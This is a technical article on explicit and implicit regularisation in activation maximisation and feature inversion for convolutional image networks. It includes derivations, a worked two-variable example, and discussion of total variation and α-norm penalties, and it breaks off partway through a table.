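# Explicit and Implicit Regularisation in Activation Maximisation and Feature Inversion for Convolutional Networks

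## The two visualisation problems and why they need regularisation

Activation maximisation and feature inversion are two methods for studying what a trained image-recognition network responds to. Activation maximisation searches for an image that makes a chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible. Feature inversion records the numbers that the network computes from a given image at some intermediate layer, then searches for another image that yields the same numbers. Both searches start from random noise. They compute how a small change to each pixel would affect the result, adjust all the pixels accordingly, and repeat these steps a few hundred times.

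Without further guidance, the search usually produces an image resembling television static, so researchers add regularisation to steer it towards images that look like photographs. Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, divide the techniques into explicit ones, which add a penalty on the image to the quantity being minimised, and implicit ones, which change the space of images searched or how distance is measured in that space.

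### What a convolutional network computes

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes this grid through a sequence of layers, each of which turns one stack of grids into another. The most important kind of layer, the convolution, holds a small array of weights called the kernel, perhaps three pixels wide and three high. The layer lays the kernel over a patch of its input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and writes the sum of the products into one cell of an output grid. It repeats this across the input. Since the weights are the same at every position, the output grid maps where in the image one pattern occurs.

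A layer has many kernels, each of which produces a map called a channel. Each cell of a channel is a neuron, and the number in it is the neuron's activation. A rectifier (ReLU) follows most convolutions and replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class, whose activation is the score for that class. During training, an algorithm runs labelled photographs through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The widely used ImageNet collection has over a million such photographs.

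Most CNNs also shrink the grids at some layers. A convolution with stride 2 moves its kernel two pixels at a time, so its output has half as many cells in each direction. Pooling divides a grid into small windows and keeps one number from each, either the largest (max-pooling) or the mean (average pooling). Shrinking the grids widens the receptive field of later neurons, which is the part of the image that can affect them. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) lists the receptive field size for every layer of AlexNet, an influential CNN from 2012. In the first layer, each field is 11 pixels wide and neighbouring fields start 4 pixels apart. By the last pooling layer, each field is 195 pixels wide and neighbouring fields start 32 pixels apart. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*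 (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) found that influence within a field follows a bell curve, so pixels near the edge have little effect and the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one.

### The two energies

Training and visualisation both use back-propagation, which applies the chain rule at each layer, from output to input, to compute a gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each variable. In training, the variables are the weights. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains that visualisation instead keeps the trained weights fixed and treats the pixels as the variables. The gradient then has the same shape as the image, so one can display it as a picture.

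Write $x$ for the image and $\Phi(x)$ for its features, meaning all the activations at a chosen layer in one long list. For inversion there is also a reference image $x_0$ with features $\Phi_0 = \Phi(x_0)$. The quantity to minimise, the energy, is

$$E_{\text{inv}}(x) = \frac{\|\Phi(x) - \Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2}.$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the two lists of features. Activations differ greatly in size from layer to layer, and the denominator removes that difference. An exact match has energy 0, and an image whose features are all zero has energy 1. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the division in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* so that the energy would have a predictable range when they balanced it against a penalty.

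For activation maximisation the energy is

$$E_{\text{act}}(x) = -\frac{1}{Z}\,\langle \Phi(x), e_i \rangle,$$

where $e_i$ is a list with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so that the inner product picks out the activation of neuron $i$, and $Z$ is a positive constant that sets the scale. The minus sign turns a search for the largest activation into a minimisation. Baust and colleagues print the formula without it, evidently by a slip, since minimising their version would suppress the neuron; Mahendran and Vedaldi have the sign.

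The target can also be a whole channel or a class. For a class, most researchers maximise the raw score before the softmax, the final step that converts scores into probabilities summing to one. A probability can rise simply because the scores of the other classes fall. Simonyan and colleagues got less striking pictures when they maximised the probability. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report the same experience in *Feature Visualization*, but add that the softmax may just be harder to optimise through.

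Gradient descent lowers either energy by repeating the step

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \tau\, \nabla E(x_t),$$

with $\tau$ a small step size. Any image that gives the network the wanted features or activation is a pre-image. One that also looks like a photograph is, in Mahendran and Vedaldi's term, a natural pre-image.

The idea is older than modern CNNs. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, trained a toy text-to-speech network on seven three-letter words, then froze the weights and propagated the error back to the input, running the network in reverse to spell words from their sounds. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, arrived at the same method independently and noted that the answer depends on the starting point. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*,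 named activation maximisation. They applied it to networks trained on 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits and 12 by 12 pixel patches of photographs, held the image's overall magnitude constant, and found that most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a CNN trained on ImageNet, with a penalty on the squared pixel values, and Mahendran and Vedaldi followed a year later with inversion.

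### Why plain descent returns noise

In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) started from a random image and maximised the "bell pepper" score of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, without any regularisation. The final image excites the neuron strongly and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained coloured noise. Olah and colleagues report that carefully tuning the step size does not remove the noise, and that although a long run tends to bring out some of what the neuron genuinely detects, the noise still dominates.

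One reason for regularisation is that far too many images produce the same output. CaffeNet maps 154,587 numbers (227 by 227 pixels in three colours) to 1,000 class scores. If the network were linear, one could change the image in at least 153,587 independent directions without changing any score. A real CNN is not linear, but it is almost linear for small enough changes, so roughly the same count applies. Training adds to the ambiguity by design, because a good classifier should give the same answer for a dog in sunlight and a dog in shade. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed five visibly different images from the 1,000 numbers that AlexNet computes just before its softmax, and the network treats all five as practically equivalent. They used a penalty to keep out static, and without one the pre-images include static too. The problem is milder in the earlier layers, several of which retain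 photographically accurate information.

Another difficulty is that training corrects the weights only for their effect on photographs, so it does not directly constrain how the network responds to images unlike those it was trained on. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe CNNs as essentially "unspecified" outside the domain of photographs. Almost every possible arrangement of pixel values lies outside that domain, including the random image where the search starts. An ordinary classifier also has no "none of these" class for such inputs.

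The noise often has the texture of a fine grid, which neither point explains. The grid comes from how the gradient passes back through layers that shrink their input. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small example in which a 2 by 2 kernel, with three weights of 1 and one of −1, is applied with stride 2 to a 16 by 16 image of ones. The windows do not overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one weight, and the gradient of the summed output is the kernel tiled across the image. Gradient ascent would therefore raise three pixels in every 2 by 2 block and lower the fourth. Since the image is uniform, this pattern comes entirely from the layer.

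Other layer designs also produce grids. ResNet-50 contains 1×1 convolutions with stride 2, and *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that three quarters of the input positions in such a layer receive no gradient. Overlapping windows only partly fix this. AlexNet's first kernel is 11 pixels wide and moves 4 pixels at a time, so along a row some pixels fall under three windows and others under two, and the gradient sums more terms at the pixels covered by three. Max-pooling passes the gradient only to the position that held the largest value in each window, whereas average pooling spreads it evenly across the window.

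In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters in full-sized networks. They followed the gradient back through a ResNet-50 and recorded how its strength was distributed between coarse and fine patterns. The share of fine patterns jumped at each max-pooling operation. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar trend, which suggests that the cause is the architecture rather than training, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling changed the result markedly. In a separate test, they removed the fine patterns from the gradient, and it still predicted the network's response to small changes in the image almost as well.

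The checkerboard is part of the correct gradient, not a numerical error, and following that gradient does excite the neuron. To a first approximation, a descent step lowers the energy by the step size times the sum of the squared gradient entries. The checkerboard's entries count in that sum like any others, so discarding them makes the energy fall less. Successive steps can also reinforce the same pattern, because strides and pooling windows sit at fixed positions on the pixel grid.

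Olah and colleagues call strided convolutions and pooling an important part of the explanation but say that they do not fully understand the rest. The early results of Erhan and colleagues fit this account, since their networks had neither strides nor pooling and gave interpretable patterns, but the images were also tiny, so the comparison is weak evidence. *Model Stitching* provides better evidence. It used a second network to score images reconstructed by gradient descent from a network with strided convolutions. The scores were higher when the second network also used strided convolutions, as expected if the noise partly reflects a design that the two networks share.

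The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network mislabel them. Nguyen and colleagues cite a barely altered photograph of a school bus that a network labels an "ostrich". Activation maximisation produces an adversarial example if it starts from a photograph, and what they call a fooling example, such as the bell pepper, if it starts from random pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions suggested that features hold a great deal of information about an image, which seemed to contradict the evidence from adversarial examples that an invisible change could alter the features arbitrarily. They resolved this by arguing that the invisible change consists of structured, fine-grained noise that is very unlikely to occur in a natural image. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which applies activation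 maximisation to directions in feature space that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "cat", reports that naive optimisation still often produces artefacts of this kind.

### Spatial frequency and natural images

"Fine-grained" here means high in spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths, orientations and strengths, which can be found with the Fourier transform. The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies carry the broad layout, such as a bright sky over dark ground, and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. A checkerboard that alternates at every pixel has the highest frequency a pixel grid can hold.

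A pattern's power is the square of its strength, and in photographs power falls steeply as frequency $f$ rises, roughly as $1/f^{\alpha}$. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports an exponent close to 2 for patches from a standard collection of nature photographs, while *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) gives a typical value of about 2.4. The relationship is surprisingly robust. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes an experiment by Ruderman in which converting every grey-scale photograph to pure black and white changed the fitted exponent by only about 0.01.

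A photograph's energy is concentrated at low frequencies. An image 224 pixels wide has frequencies from 1 to 112 cycles. If the power in each wave pattern falls exactly as $1/f^2$, the total energy at each frequency falls as $1/f$, because the number of distinct patterns grows in proportion to $f$. Half of the energy then lies below about 11 cycles, in roughly one per cent of the patterns. Random static has only about one per cent of its energy there, because it spreads its energy evenly across the patterns.

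A search can distinguish static from a photograph without any information about particular objects, such as dogs or bell peppers, and many regularisers rely on little more than this distinction. Total variation, for instance, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which are large in static and mostly small in a photograph. But an object's outline also creates sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so a regulariser that simply suppresses high frequencies will blur the outline along with the noise.

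## What separates a penalty from a change of search space

To separate explicit from implicit regularisation, Baust and colleagues write every method as

$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{F}} \; D(x) + \lambda R(x).$$

Here $D$ is the data term, which can be either of the two energies above, $R$ is a penalty that depends only on the image, $\lambda$ is its weight, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the space of images. Explicit methods add $R$, while implicit methods change $\mathcal{F}$ or its metric, the rule for measuring distance between images.

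The distinction is older than its use on neural networks. In image registration, the task of warping one image (often a medical scan) until it lines up with another, a 2010 tutorial at the medical-imaging conference MICCAI listed four ways to keep the warp smooth: describe it with few parameters, work in a space of smooth functions, filter the warp, or add a penalty. Baust, Zikic and Navab (2010), in *Diffusion-based Regularisation Strategies for Variational Level Set Segmentation*, used the words "explicit" and "implicit" for methods that trace the outlines of objects. They showed that smoothing the whole solution after each step amounts to adding a penalty on its slopes, while applying the same filter only to the gradient amounts to changing the metric.

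The same rule sorts the visualisation methods:

| Explicit: add a term to the energy | Implicit: change the space or its metric |
|---|---|
| Total variation | Smoothing the gradient with a Gaussian filter |
| Smoothing the image with a Gaussian filter | Smoothing the gradient with a Sobolev filter |
| Smoothing the image with a bilateral filter | Building the image from several scales |
| Smoothing the image with a Sobolev filter | Producing the image with a trained or untrained network |

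The entries for Sobolev filters, which blur less than Gaussian ones, follow Baust and colleagues, who treat smoothing the gradient alone as a change of metric. A scheme that smooths both the gradient and the image belongs in both columns. The bilateral filter, which smooths within regions but not across edges, doesn't correspond to a simple penalty, but Baust and colleagues class it as explicit because it resembles a known diffusion process. They leave out jitter, the random shifting of the image between steps.

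### Three kinds of implicit regularisation

Changing the function space from $L^2$ to the Sobolev space $H^1$ restricts which continuous images are allowed. $L^2$, the usual space, admits any image whose squared brightness has a finite integral, including one with a clean jump from black to white. $H^1$ also requires the squared slope to have a finite integral, which rules out such jumps. On a pixel grid, the two spaces contain the same images, because neighbouring values in a finite array always have finite differences.

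Only the measure of distance still differs. In $H^1$ the squared length of an image is the sum of its squared pixel values plus $\gamma$ times the sum of its squared neighbour differences, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The second term leaves the length of a uniform image unchanged but multiplies the squared length of a one-pixel checkerboard by about $1 + 8\gamma$. A step of fixed length therefore takes the search further towards a smooth image than towards a checkerboard. The same gap between continuous and digital images arises in Habring and Holler (2022), who proved that certain convolutional networks can generate only continuous images. Their result requires an infinitely fine grid, and they connect it to real networks by letting the resolution grow without limit.

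Since the column headed "implicit" mixes methods that work quite differently, it helps to divide them by what they alter. Some change only the coordinates or the metric and leave every image reachable. Smoothing the gradient is one of these, as Zikic, Kamen and Navab, in *Unifying Characterization of Deformable Registration Methods Based on the Inherent Parametrization*, showed for image registration. Place a Gaussian bump on every pixel, let $p$ list the heights of the bumps, and let the matrix $B$ add them up, so that $x = Bp$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $p$ is $B^{\top}\nabla E$. A descent step on the heights therefore changes the image by

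$$-\tau\, B B^{\top} \nabla E.$$

The matrix $P = BB^{\top}$ is a Gaussian blur wider than $B$, so ordinary descent on the bumps is the same as descent on the pixels with a blurred gradient. Searching over rescaled Fourier coefficients is also a change of coordinates.

Other methods shrink the set of reachable images. Nguyen and colleagues describe a trained generator, a network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. The set of images it can produce therefore has at most 4,096 dimensions, compared with 154,587 for CaffeNet's input. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) visualises groups of neurons with *magnitude-constrained optimisation*, which fixes the strength of every striped Fourier pattern and adjusts only its phase, meaning the position of the stripes. This removes about half of the variables.

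A limit on the number of steps can also put some images out of reach in practice. *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) searches over the two million weights of an untrained network that outputs the image. Such a network can reproduce almost any image, including static, but descent takes much longer to reach static than a photograph, so the method stops early. *Regularization by architecture* (Dittmer, Kluth and colleagues, 2018) considers the extreme case of a network whose output is simply its parameters. The method then reduces to plain gradient descent on the image, and early stopping is the only regularisation left.

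The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. For example, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of two pixels multiplies the amplitude of the highest horizontal frequency by a few billionths. The blur is invertible in exact arithmetic, so smoothing the gradient with it excludes no image, but a search of a few hundred steps will not build up a pattern that fine.

### A worked example

Suppose an image has two components, a low-frequency pattern of strength $l$ and a high-frequency pattern of strength $h$. The network computes one feature, $l + 2h$, so it responds twice as strongly to the high-frequency pattern. The target is 5 and the data term is $(l + 2h - 5)^2$. Every pair on the line $l + 2h = 5$ matches the target, and regularisation determines which pair the search returns. Each search starts from a blank image, with $l = h = 0$.

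Each step of plain gradient descent changes $h$ by twice as much as $l$, so the search moves in a straight line from the origin and reaches the target at $(1, 2)$, an image made mostly of fine pattern.

If we now smooth the gradient so that $h$ moves 16 times more slowly, $h$ gains 2/16 for each unit that $l$ gains, and the search ends at $(4, 0.5)$. Plain descent in the coordinates $l$ and $k = 4h$ gives the same answer. The feature becomes $l + k/2$, and the search ends at $l = 4$ and $k = 2$, so $h = 0.5$. A factor of 4 in the coordinate slows $h$ by a factor of 16 because it applies once in the gradient and again when $k$ is converted back to $h$.

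Smoothing the image after each step multiplies $h$ by a fixed fraction and leaves $l$ unchanged. $l$ stops changing only when the feature equals 5, and $h$ then stops changing only at 0, so the search ends at $(5, 0)$. Adding a penalty on $h^2$ alone gives the same minimum, whatever its weight.

Finally, leave the descent as it was and add the penalty $\lambda(l^2 + 16h^2)$. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

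$$(l, h) = \frac{(5,\; 0.625)}{1.25 + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$ the result is about $(3.33, 0.42)$. The feature reaches only 4.17, because the optimum gives up some of the match for an image with a lower penalty. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the result approaches $(4, 0.5)$, the point the smoothed gradient reached. At exactly $\lambda = 0$ the penalty has no effect, and all the points on the line are equally good.

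| Method | Result $(l, h)$ | Feature | $l^2 + 16h^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain descent | (1, 2) | 5 | 65 |
| Smoothed gradient | (4, 0.5) | 5 | 20 |
| Smoothed image | (5, 0) | 5 | 25 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 0.25$ | (3.33, 0.42) | 4.17 | 13.9 |
| Penalty, $\lambda \to 0$ | (4, 0.5) | 5 | 20 |

Forbidding $h$ altogether, which shrinks the set of reachable images, would also give $(5, 0)$. The methods give different results when a neuron detects fine texture. If the feature is $2h$ and the target is still 5, descent with a smoothed gradient reaches $h = 2.5$, but more slowly. Smoothing the image settles on a compromise below 2.5, and a search without $h$ cannot change the feature.

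### When the two families agree exactly

The match between the smoothed gradient and the vanishing penalty is no coincidence of the numbers. Suppose the features are linear, $\Phi(x) = Ax$, with fewer features than pixels and with independent rows in $A$. Let $P$ be any symmetric positive definite matrix, such as an invertible blur. Descent that multiplies the gradient by $P$, which optimisation theory calls preconditioning, takes the step

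$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \tau P A^{\top}(A x_t - \Phi_0).$$

Every step adds $PA^{\top}$ times some vector. A search that starts from zero therefore always has the form $x_t = PA^{\top}c_t$. With a small enough step size it converges to an exact match, so its end point satisfies $APA^{\top}c = \Phi_0$, which gives

$$x^{*} = P A^{\top}(A P A^{\top})^{-1}\Phi_0.$$

Among all exact matches, $x^{*}$ has the smallest value of $x^{\top}P^{-1}x$. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) states this result for regression, where the unknowns are a model's weights rather than pixels. Any exact match can be written as $x^{*} + d$, where $Ad = 0$. The cross term $x^{*\top}P^{-1}d$ equals $c^{\top}Ad$, which is zero. The value at $x^{*} + d$ therefore exceeds the value at $x^{*}$ by $d^{\top}P^{-1}d$, which is positive unless $d = 0$.

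The penalised energy $\|Ax - \Phi_0\|^2 + \lambda x^{\top}P^{-1}x$ has its minimum at

$$x_\lambda = P A^{\top}(A P A^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}\Phi_0,$$

which tends to $x^{*}$ as $\lambda$ goes to 0. The penalty matrix is the inverse of the filter: slowing a pattern 16-fold corresponds to charging 16 times as much for its square. Amari and colleagues note that momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next, leaves the end point unchanged.

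The correspondence is even closer for activation maximisation. A linear activation $a^{\top}x$ has no maximum, so the search would never converge. After $T$ steps from zero, it reaches $\tau T P a$. The penalised energy $-a^{\top}x + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}x^{\top}P^{-1}x$ has its minimum at $Pa/\lambda$. The two images are identical when $\lambda = 1/(\tau T)$, so choosing the number of steps is equivalent to choosing the penalty weight.

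### Where the agreement breaks down

The derivation assumed a start from zero, but most visualisations start from noise. *On Optimal Interpolation In Linear Regression* (2021) shows that, in general, preconditioned descent from $x_0$ ends at the exact match nearest to $x_0$, with distance measured by $P^{-1}$. If the worked example starts at $(0, 3)$, an image of pure fine pattern, plain descent ends at $(-0.2, 2.6)$. Descent with the smoothed gradient ends at $(-0.8, 2.9)$ and keeps more of the initial noise, because smoothing the gradient slows the removal of fine detail as much as its growth. The smoothed image still ends at $(5, 0)$, and the minimum of the penalised energy does not depend on the start. This is a good reason to start from a faint or smooth image when only the gradient is smoothed.

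The proof fails at a different step for deep networks. Their features are nonlinear, so the Jacobian replaces $A$ and changes at every step of the optimisation. The steps no longer add up to $PA^{\top}$ times a vector for any single $A$, so the cross term need not vanish.

Sometimes no penalty can reproduce the effect of gradient descent. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (2020) proves that even for a single rectified neuron, no explicit function of the weights determines which solution gradient descent reaches. The theorem concerns training, but it also applies to inverting one layer of rectified features. The neuron rectifies the inner product of weights and input, which play symmetrical roles, so inversion is the same problem with pixels in place of weights.

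Some non-linear coordinates act like a change in how distance is measured. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) identifies a sufficient condition for this, called a "commuting parametrization". Roughly, following the gradient of one output and then that of another must lead to the same place in either order. For infinitely small steps, gradient descent in such coordinates is equivalent to mirror descent in the original ones. Mirror descent is a form of gradient descent whose measure of distance can vary from place to place. A linear change of coordinates, such as rescaling Fourier coefficients, always meets the condition, but the weights of a deep network that generates an image are generally not guaranteed to meet it.

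Adam, the adaptive optimiser behind most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*, divides each coordinate's step by a running average of how large its gradients have been. In the worked example this cancels the difference in gradient size, so both coordinates move equally fast. In the original coordinates Adam moves along the diagonal to about $(1.67, 1.67)$, and in the coordinates $l$ and $4h$ it ends near $(3.33, 0.83)$. Plain gradient descent ends at a different point in each case, so the penalty that matches one optimiser does not match the other. The theory for adaptive optimisers is still incomplete. *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime* (2026) studies preconditioners that act non-linearly on the gradient, but for those that treat directions unequally it leaves an exact description of the end point to future work.

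At least for linear features, one can always construct an equivalent norm once the solution is known. *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (2020) proves that any exact solution an optimiser finds is the smallest in some norm. But that norm may have little to do with images. For example, the point $(5, 0)$ minimises $l^2 + 4lh + 9h^2$ on the line of exact matches. This expression equals $(l + 2h)^2 + 5h^2$, so it depends on the feature $l + 2h$, whereas a useful image prior should be the same for every neuron.

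### Stopping early as a penalty

Mathematicians had found by the 1970s that stopping gradient descent early stabilises the solution of ill-posed linear problems, in which small errors in the data cause large errors in the answer. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had found that it also helped train neural networks. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared early stopping with ridge regression, which adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of squared unknowns.

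Ridge regression and early stopping both shrink the exact solution by an amount that depends on direction. Let $s$ measure how strongly the data respond to a change in a given direction (an eigenvalue of $A^{\top}A$, up to scale). Ridge regression recovers a fraction $s/(s + \lambda)$ of the solution in that direction. Gradient descent from zero in very small steps recovers $1 - e^{-ts}$, where $t$ is the step size times the number of steps taken before stopping. With $t = 1/\lambda = 1$, ridge recovers 0.80 of the solution in a strong direction with $s = 4$, and early stopping recovers 0.98. In a weak direction with $s = 0.1$, both recover about 0.09. No choice of $\lambda$ makes the two agree in all directions, but when $t = 1/\lambda$ the expected squared error of early stopping is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge.

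Ali and colleagues also found an exact equivalence. At every moment, the current solution minimises the squared error plus a quadratic penalty, which charges

$$\frac{s}{e^{ts} - 1}$$

for each squared unit in a direction of strength $s$. For weak directions this is close to $1/t$, the ridge penalty, and for strong ones it is almost zero. A similar formula holds for ordinary descent with finite steps.

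In visualisation, $s$ depends on the network, so the penalty falls on patterns that barely excite the features and spares those that excite them strongly, such as fooling noise. Early stopping therefore helps only in coordinates that already favour natural images. In the worked example, stopping plain descent halfway gives $(0.5, 1)$, which is fainter than $(1, 2)$ but has the same proportion of fine pattern. Stopping descent with the smoothed gradient halfway gives $(2, 0.25)$, which is the minimum of the penalised energy at $\lambda = 1.25$.

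*Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) extends the correspondence to mirror descent, with a matching penalty that need not be quadratic. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) measures implicit penalties from how weight updates deviate from the gradient of the training loss, and recovers the quadratic penalty that early stopping produces. Papers disagree on whether explicit or implicit regularisation predicts better. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds that the best explicit penalty can be nearly optimal in cases where the best stopping time cannot, while *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025) concludes that implicit regularisation dominates. Both concern prediction error in linear regression, which is a poor guide to whether an image looks natural.

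### Other ways to draw the line

Learning theorists divide the same methods differently. *Sharp Risk Bounds for Early-Stopping in Gaussian Linear Regression* (2025) counts both penalties and constraints as explicit, and reserves "implicit" for what the optimiser does by itself. By that definition, restricting the search to a trained generator's output is explicit. *Implicit Regularization Effects of the Sobolev Norms in Image Processing* (2021) applies "implicit" to changing the data term so that it measures the mismatch with a norm that weights frequencies unequally. *SALVE* (2025) calls random transformations of the image "implicit regularizers" and uses them alongside explicit penalties on total variation and pixel size.

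A restricted search space can also be written as a penalty. Ulyanov and colleagues do this with a penalty that is 0 for every image the network can produce and infinite for every other. This is correct but of little practical use, since such a penalty has no gradient to follow. It also doesn't explain what regularises their own method. If the network can produce almost any image, the penalty is 0 almost everywhere, and the regularisation comes from limiting the number of optimisation steps.

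Dittmer and colleagues try a softer version, with a term $\lambda\|x - \varphi_\theta(z)\|^2$ that penalises the squared distance between the image $x$ and the network's output $\varphi_\theta(z)$. They treat $\lambda$ as a Lagrange multiplier, which would enforce the constraint exactly. But the gradient of a squared distance is zero wherever the distance is zero, so a finite $\lambda$ generally lets $x$ leave the set of network outputs. The constraint holds strictly only in the limit as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

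Nguyen and colleagues focus more on where the assumptions come from, and separate hand-designed priors from learned ones. This grouping does not match the division by mechanism. Baust and colleagues put an untrained network and a trained generator in the same cell of their table, although the untrained network is as hand-designed as total variation. The origin of a prior matters for interpretation because a learned prior may add details that the network under study never learned. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed priors may also introduce outside biases.

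In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues order methods by strength of regularisation, from none through frequency penalties, random transformations and learned priors to real photographs from a dataset. They describe blurring the image as an implicit way to penalise noise, whereas Baust and colleagues call it explicit. Smoothing the gradient, which amounts to a change of coordinates, has no clear place on the scale. Olah and colleagues doubt that it is a regulariser at all, since high frequencies can still form if the gradient consistently favours them. It leaves the minima where they were and changes only which one the search reaches. They ask whether it only speeds up progress towards a result that plain descent would eventually reach, and they report evidence on both sides. Their images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that the searches were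 far from finished. But with every other regulariser turned off, smoothing the gradient still seemed to reduce the noise.

In the linear case, preconditioning affects only the speed of descent if the energy has a single minimum. If the minima form a continuous set, as they do when there are fewer features than pixels, it also affects which minimum descent reaches. In the worked example, plain descent stops at $(1, 2)$, and more iterations will not move it to $(4, 0.5)$.

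## Penalties on pixel range and pixel differences

The formula of an explicit penalty affects which image minimises the energy. The simplest penalties are designed by hand to reflect that pixel values in photographs stay within a limited range and that neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

### Limiting the range of pixel values

Simonyan and colleagues searched for the image that maximises

$$S_c(x) - \lambda \|x\|^2,$$

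where $S_c$ is the score of class $c$ and $\|x\|^2$ is the sum of the squared pixel values. They had trained their network on photographs from which they first subtracted the average training image. A pixel value of zero therefore means "as in the average photograph", and the penalty charges for departures from that average. The search starts at zero, and they add the average image back to the result for display.

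This penalty limits the image's contrast but does not change its texture. For a linear score with gradient $w$, the best image is $w/(2\lambda)$, a rescaled copy of the gradient that keeps all its fine noise. Changing $\lambda$ scales the noise and the rest of the image equally.

Activation maximisation still needs a limit of this kind. In a network built only from convolutions, rectifiers and pooling, without constant offsets, doubling every pixel value doubles every activation, so the search could raise the activation indefinitely by increasing the contrast. With offsets, the activations are no longer exactly proportional to the pixel values, but this matters little once those values are large. AlexNet also has normalisation layers, which divide each activation by a measure of the activations around it. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that rescaling the image then has no effect on the output,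 so the data term does not determine the contrast. Inversion of a network without normalisation is less affected by this problem, because the target features fix the scale.

In their 2015 conference paper on inversion, Mahendran and Vedaldi replaced the squares with sixth powers, using the α-norm $\sum_i |x_i|^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha = 6$, again after subtracting the mean. If the penalty is scaled to be 1 for a pixel of typical magnitude $B$, squares give a penalty of 1/4 at $B/2$ and 4 at $2B$, while sixth powers give 1/64 and 64. Sixth powers therefore penalise moderate contrast very little and extreme values heavily.

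A high exponent also makes the contrast of the result depend less on how strongly the neuron responds. Suppose that multiplying the contrast of an image by $c$ changes its activation to $cs$ and its penalty to $\lambda c^{\alpha}$. The contrast that maximises activation minus penalty is then proportional to $(s/\lambda)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$. If one neuron responds twice as strongly as another, its image has twice the contrast when $\alpha = 2$ but only about 15 per cent more when $\alpha = 6$.

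The 2016 version treats the three colour values of a pixel together:

$$N_\alpha(x) = \frac{1}{HW B^{\alpha}} \sum_{v,u} \Big( \sum_k x(v,u,k)^2 \Big)^{\alpha/2}.$$

Here $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the image, $v$ and $u$ give the pixel's position, and $k$ runs over red, green and blue. The inner sum is the squared length of the pixel's colour vector, and $B$ is now the typical length. The earlier formula added the sixth powers of the three values separately, which Mahendran and Vedaldi thought might slightly bias the colours. It does favour some colours, because it penalises a vector that lies entirely in the red channel nine times as much as one of the same length spread equally over all three.

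They also added a hard bound of $B_+ = 2B$ on the length of each colour vector. The soft penalty was still useful, because they found that pixels tended to saturate without it. If the score is linear, for example, and there is no soft penalty, only the bound limits contrast, so every pixel that affects the score ends up at the limit.

Neither method makes the colours realistic. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) reports that an α-norm suppresses extreme colour values but does not improve the overall distribution of colours. Mahendran and Vedaldi found strange colours in images from VGG-VD-16, a deeper network without normalisation layers. The images were strongly saturated for convolutional neurons and washed out for class neurons. They attribute both effects to the missing normalisation, but that alone can hardly explain two opposite results.

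### Total variation and its exponent

For the differences between neighbouring pixels in a single colour channel, Mahendran and Vedaldi use the penalty

$$R_{\mathrm{TV}^{\beta}}(x) = \sum_{v,u} \Big( \big(x(v,u{+}1) - x(v,u)\big)^2 + \big(x(v{+}1,u) - x(v,u)\big)^2 \Big)^{\beta/2}$$

and add up the channels. The expression in the outer brackets is the squared slope of the image at one pixel. With $\beta = 1$ the formula is total variation, which Rudin, Osher and Fatemi introduced for image restoration in 1992. Higher exponents charge relatively more for steep slopes.

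Four small patterns illustrate the effect of $\beta$. One is a single pixel of brightness 1 on a black background, and another is the same pixel softened, with its four nearest neighbours raised to 1/4. The other two go from black to white, one in a single jump and one in a ramp of ten equal steps. The last two columns give their penalties per row of pixels.

| $\beta$ | Lone pixel | Softened pixel | Sharp edge | Ten-step ramp |
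|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.41 | 4.70 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3.68 | 3.63 | 1 | 0.32 |
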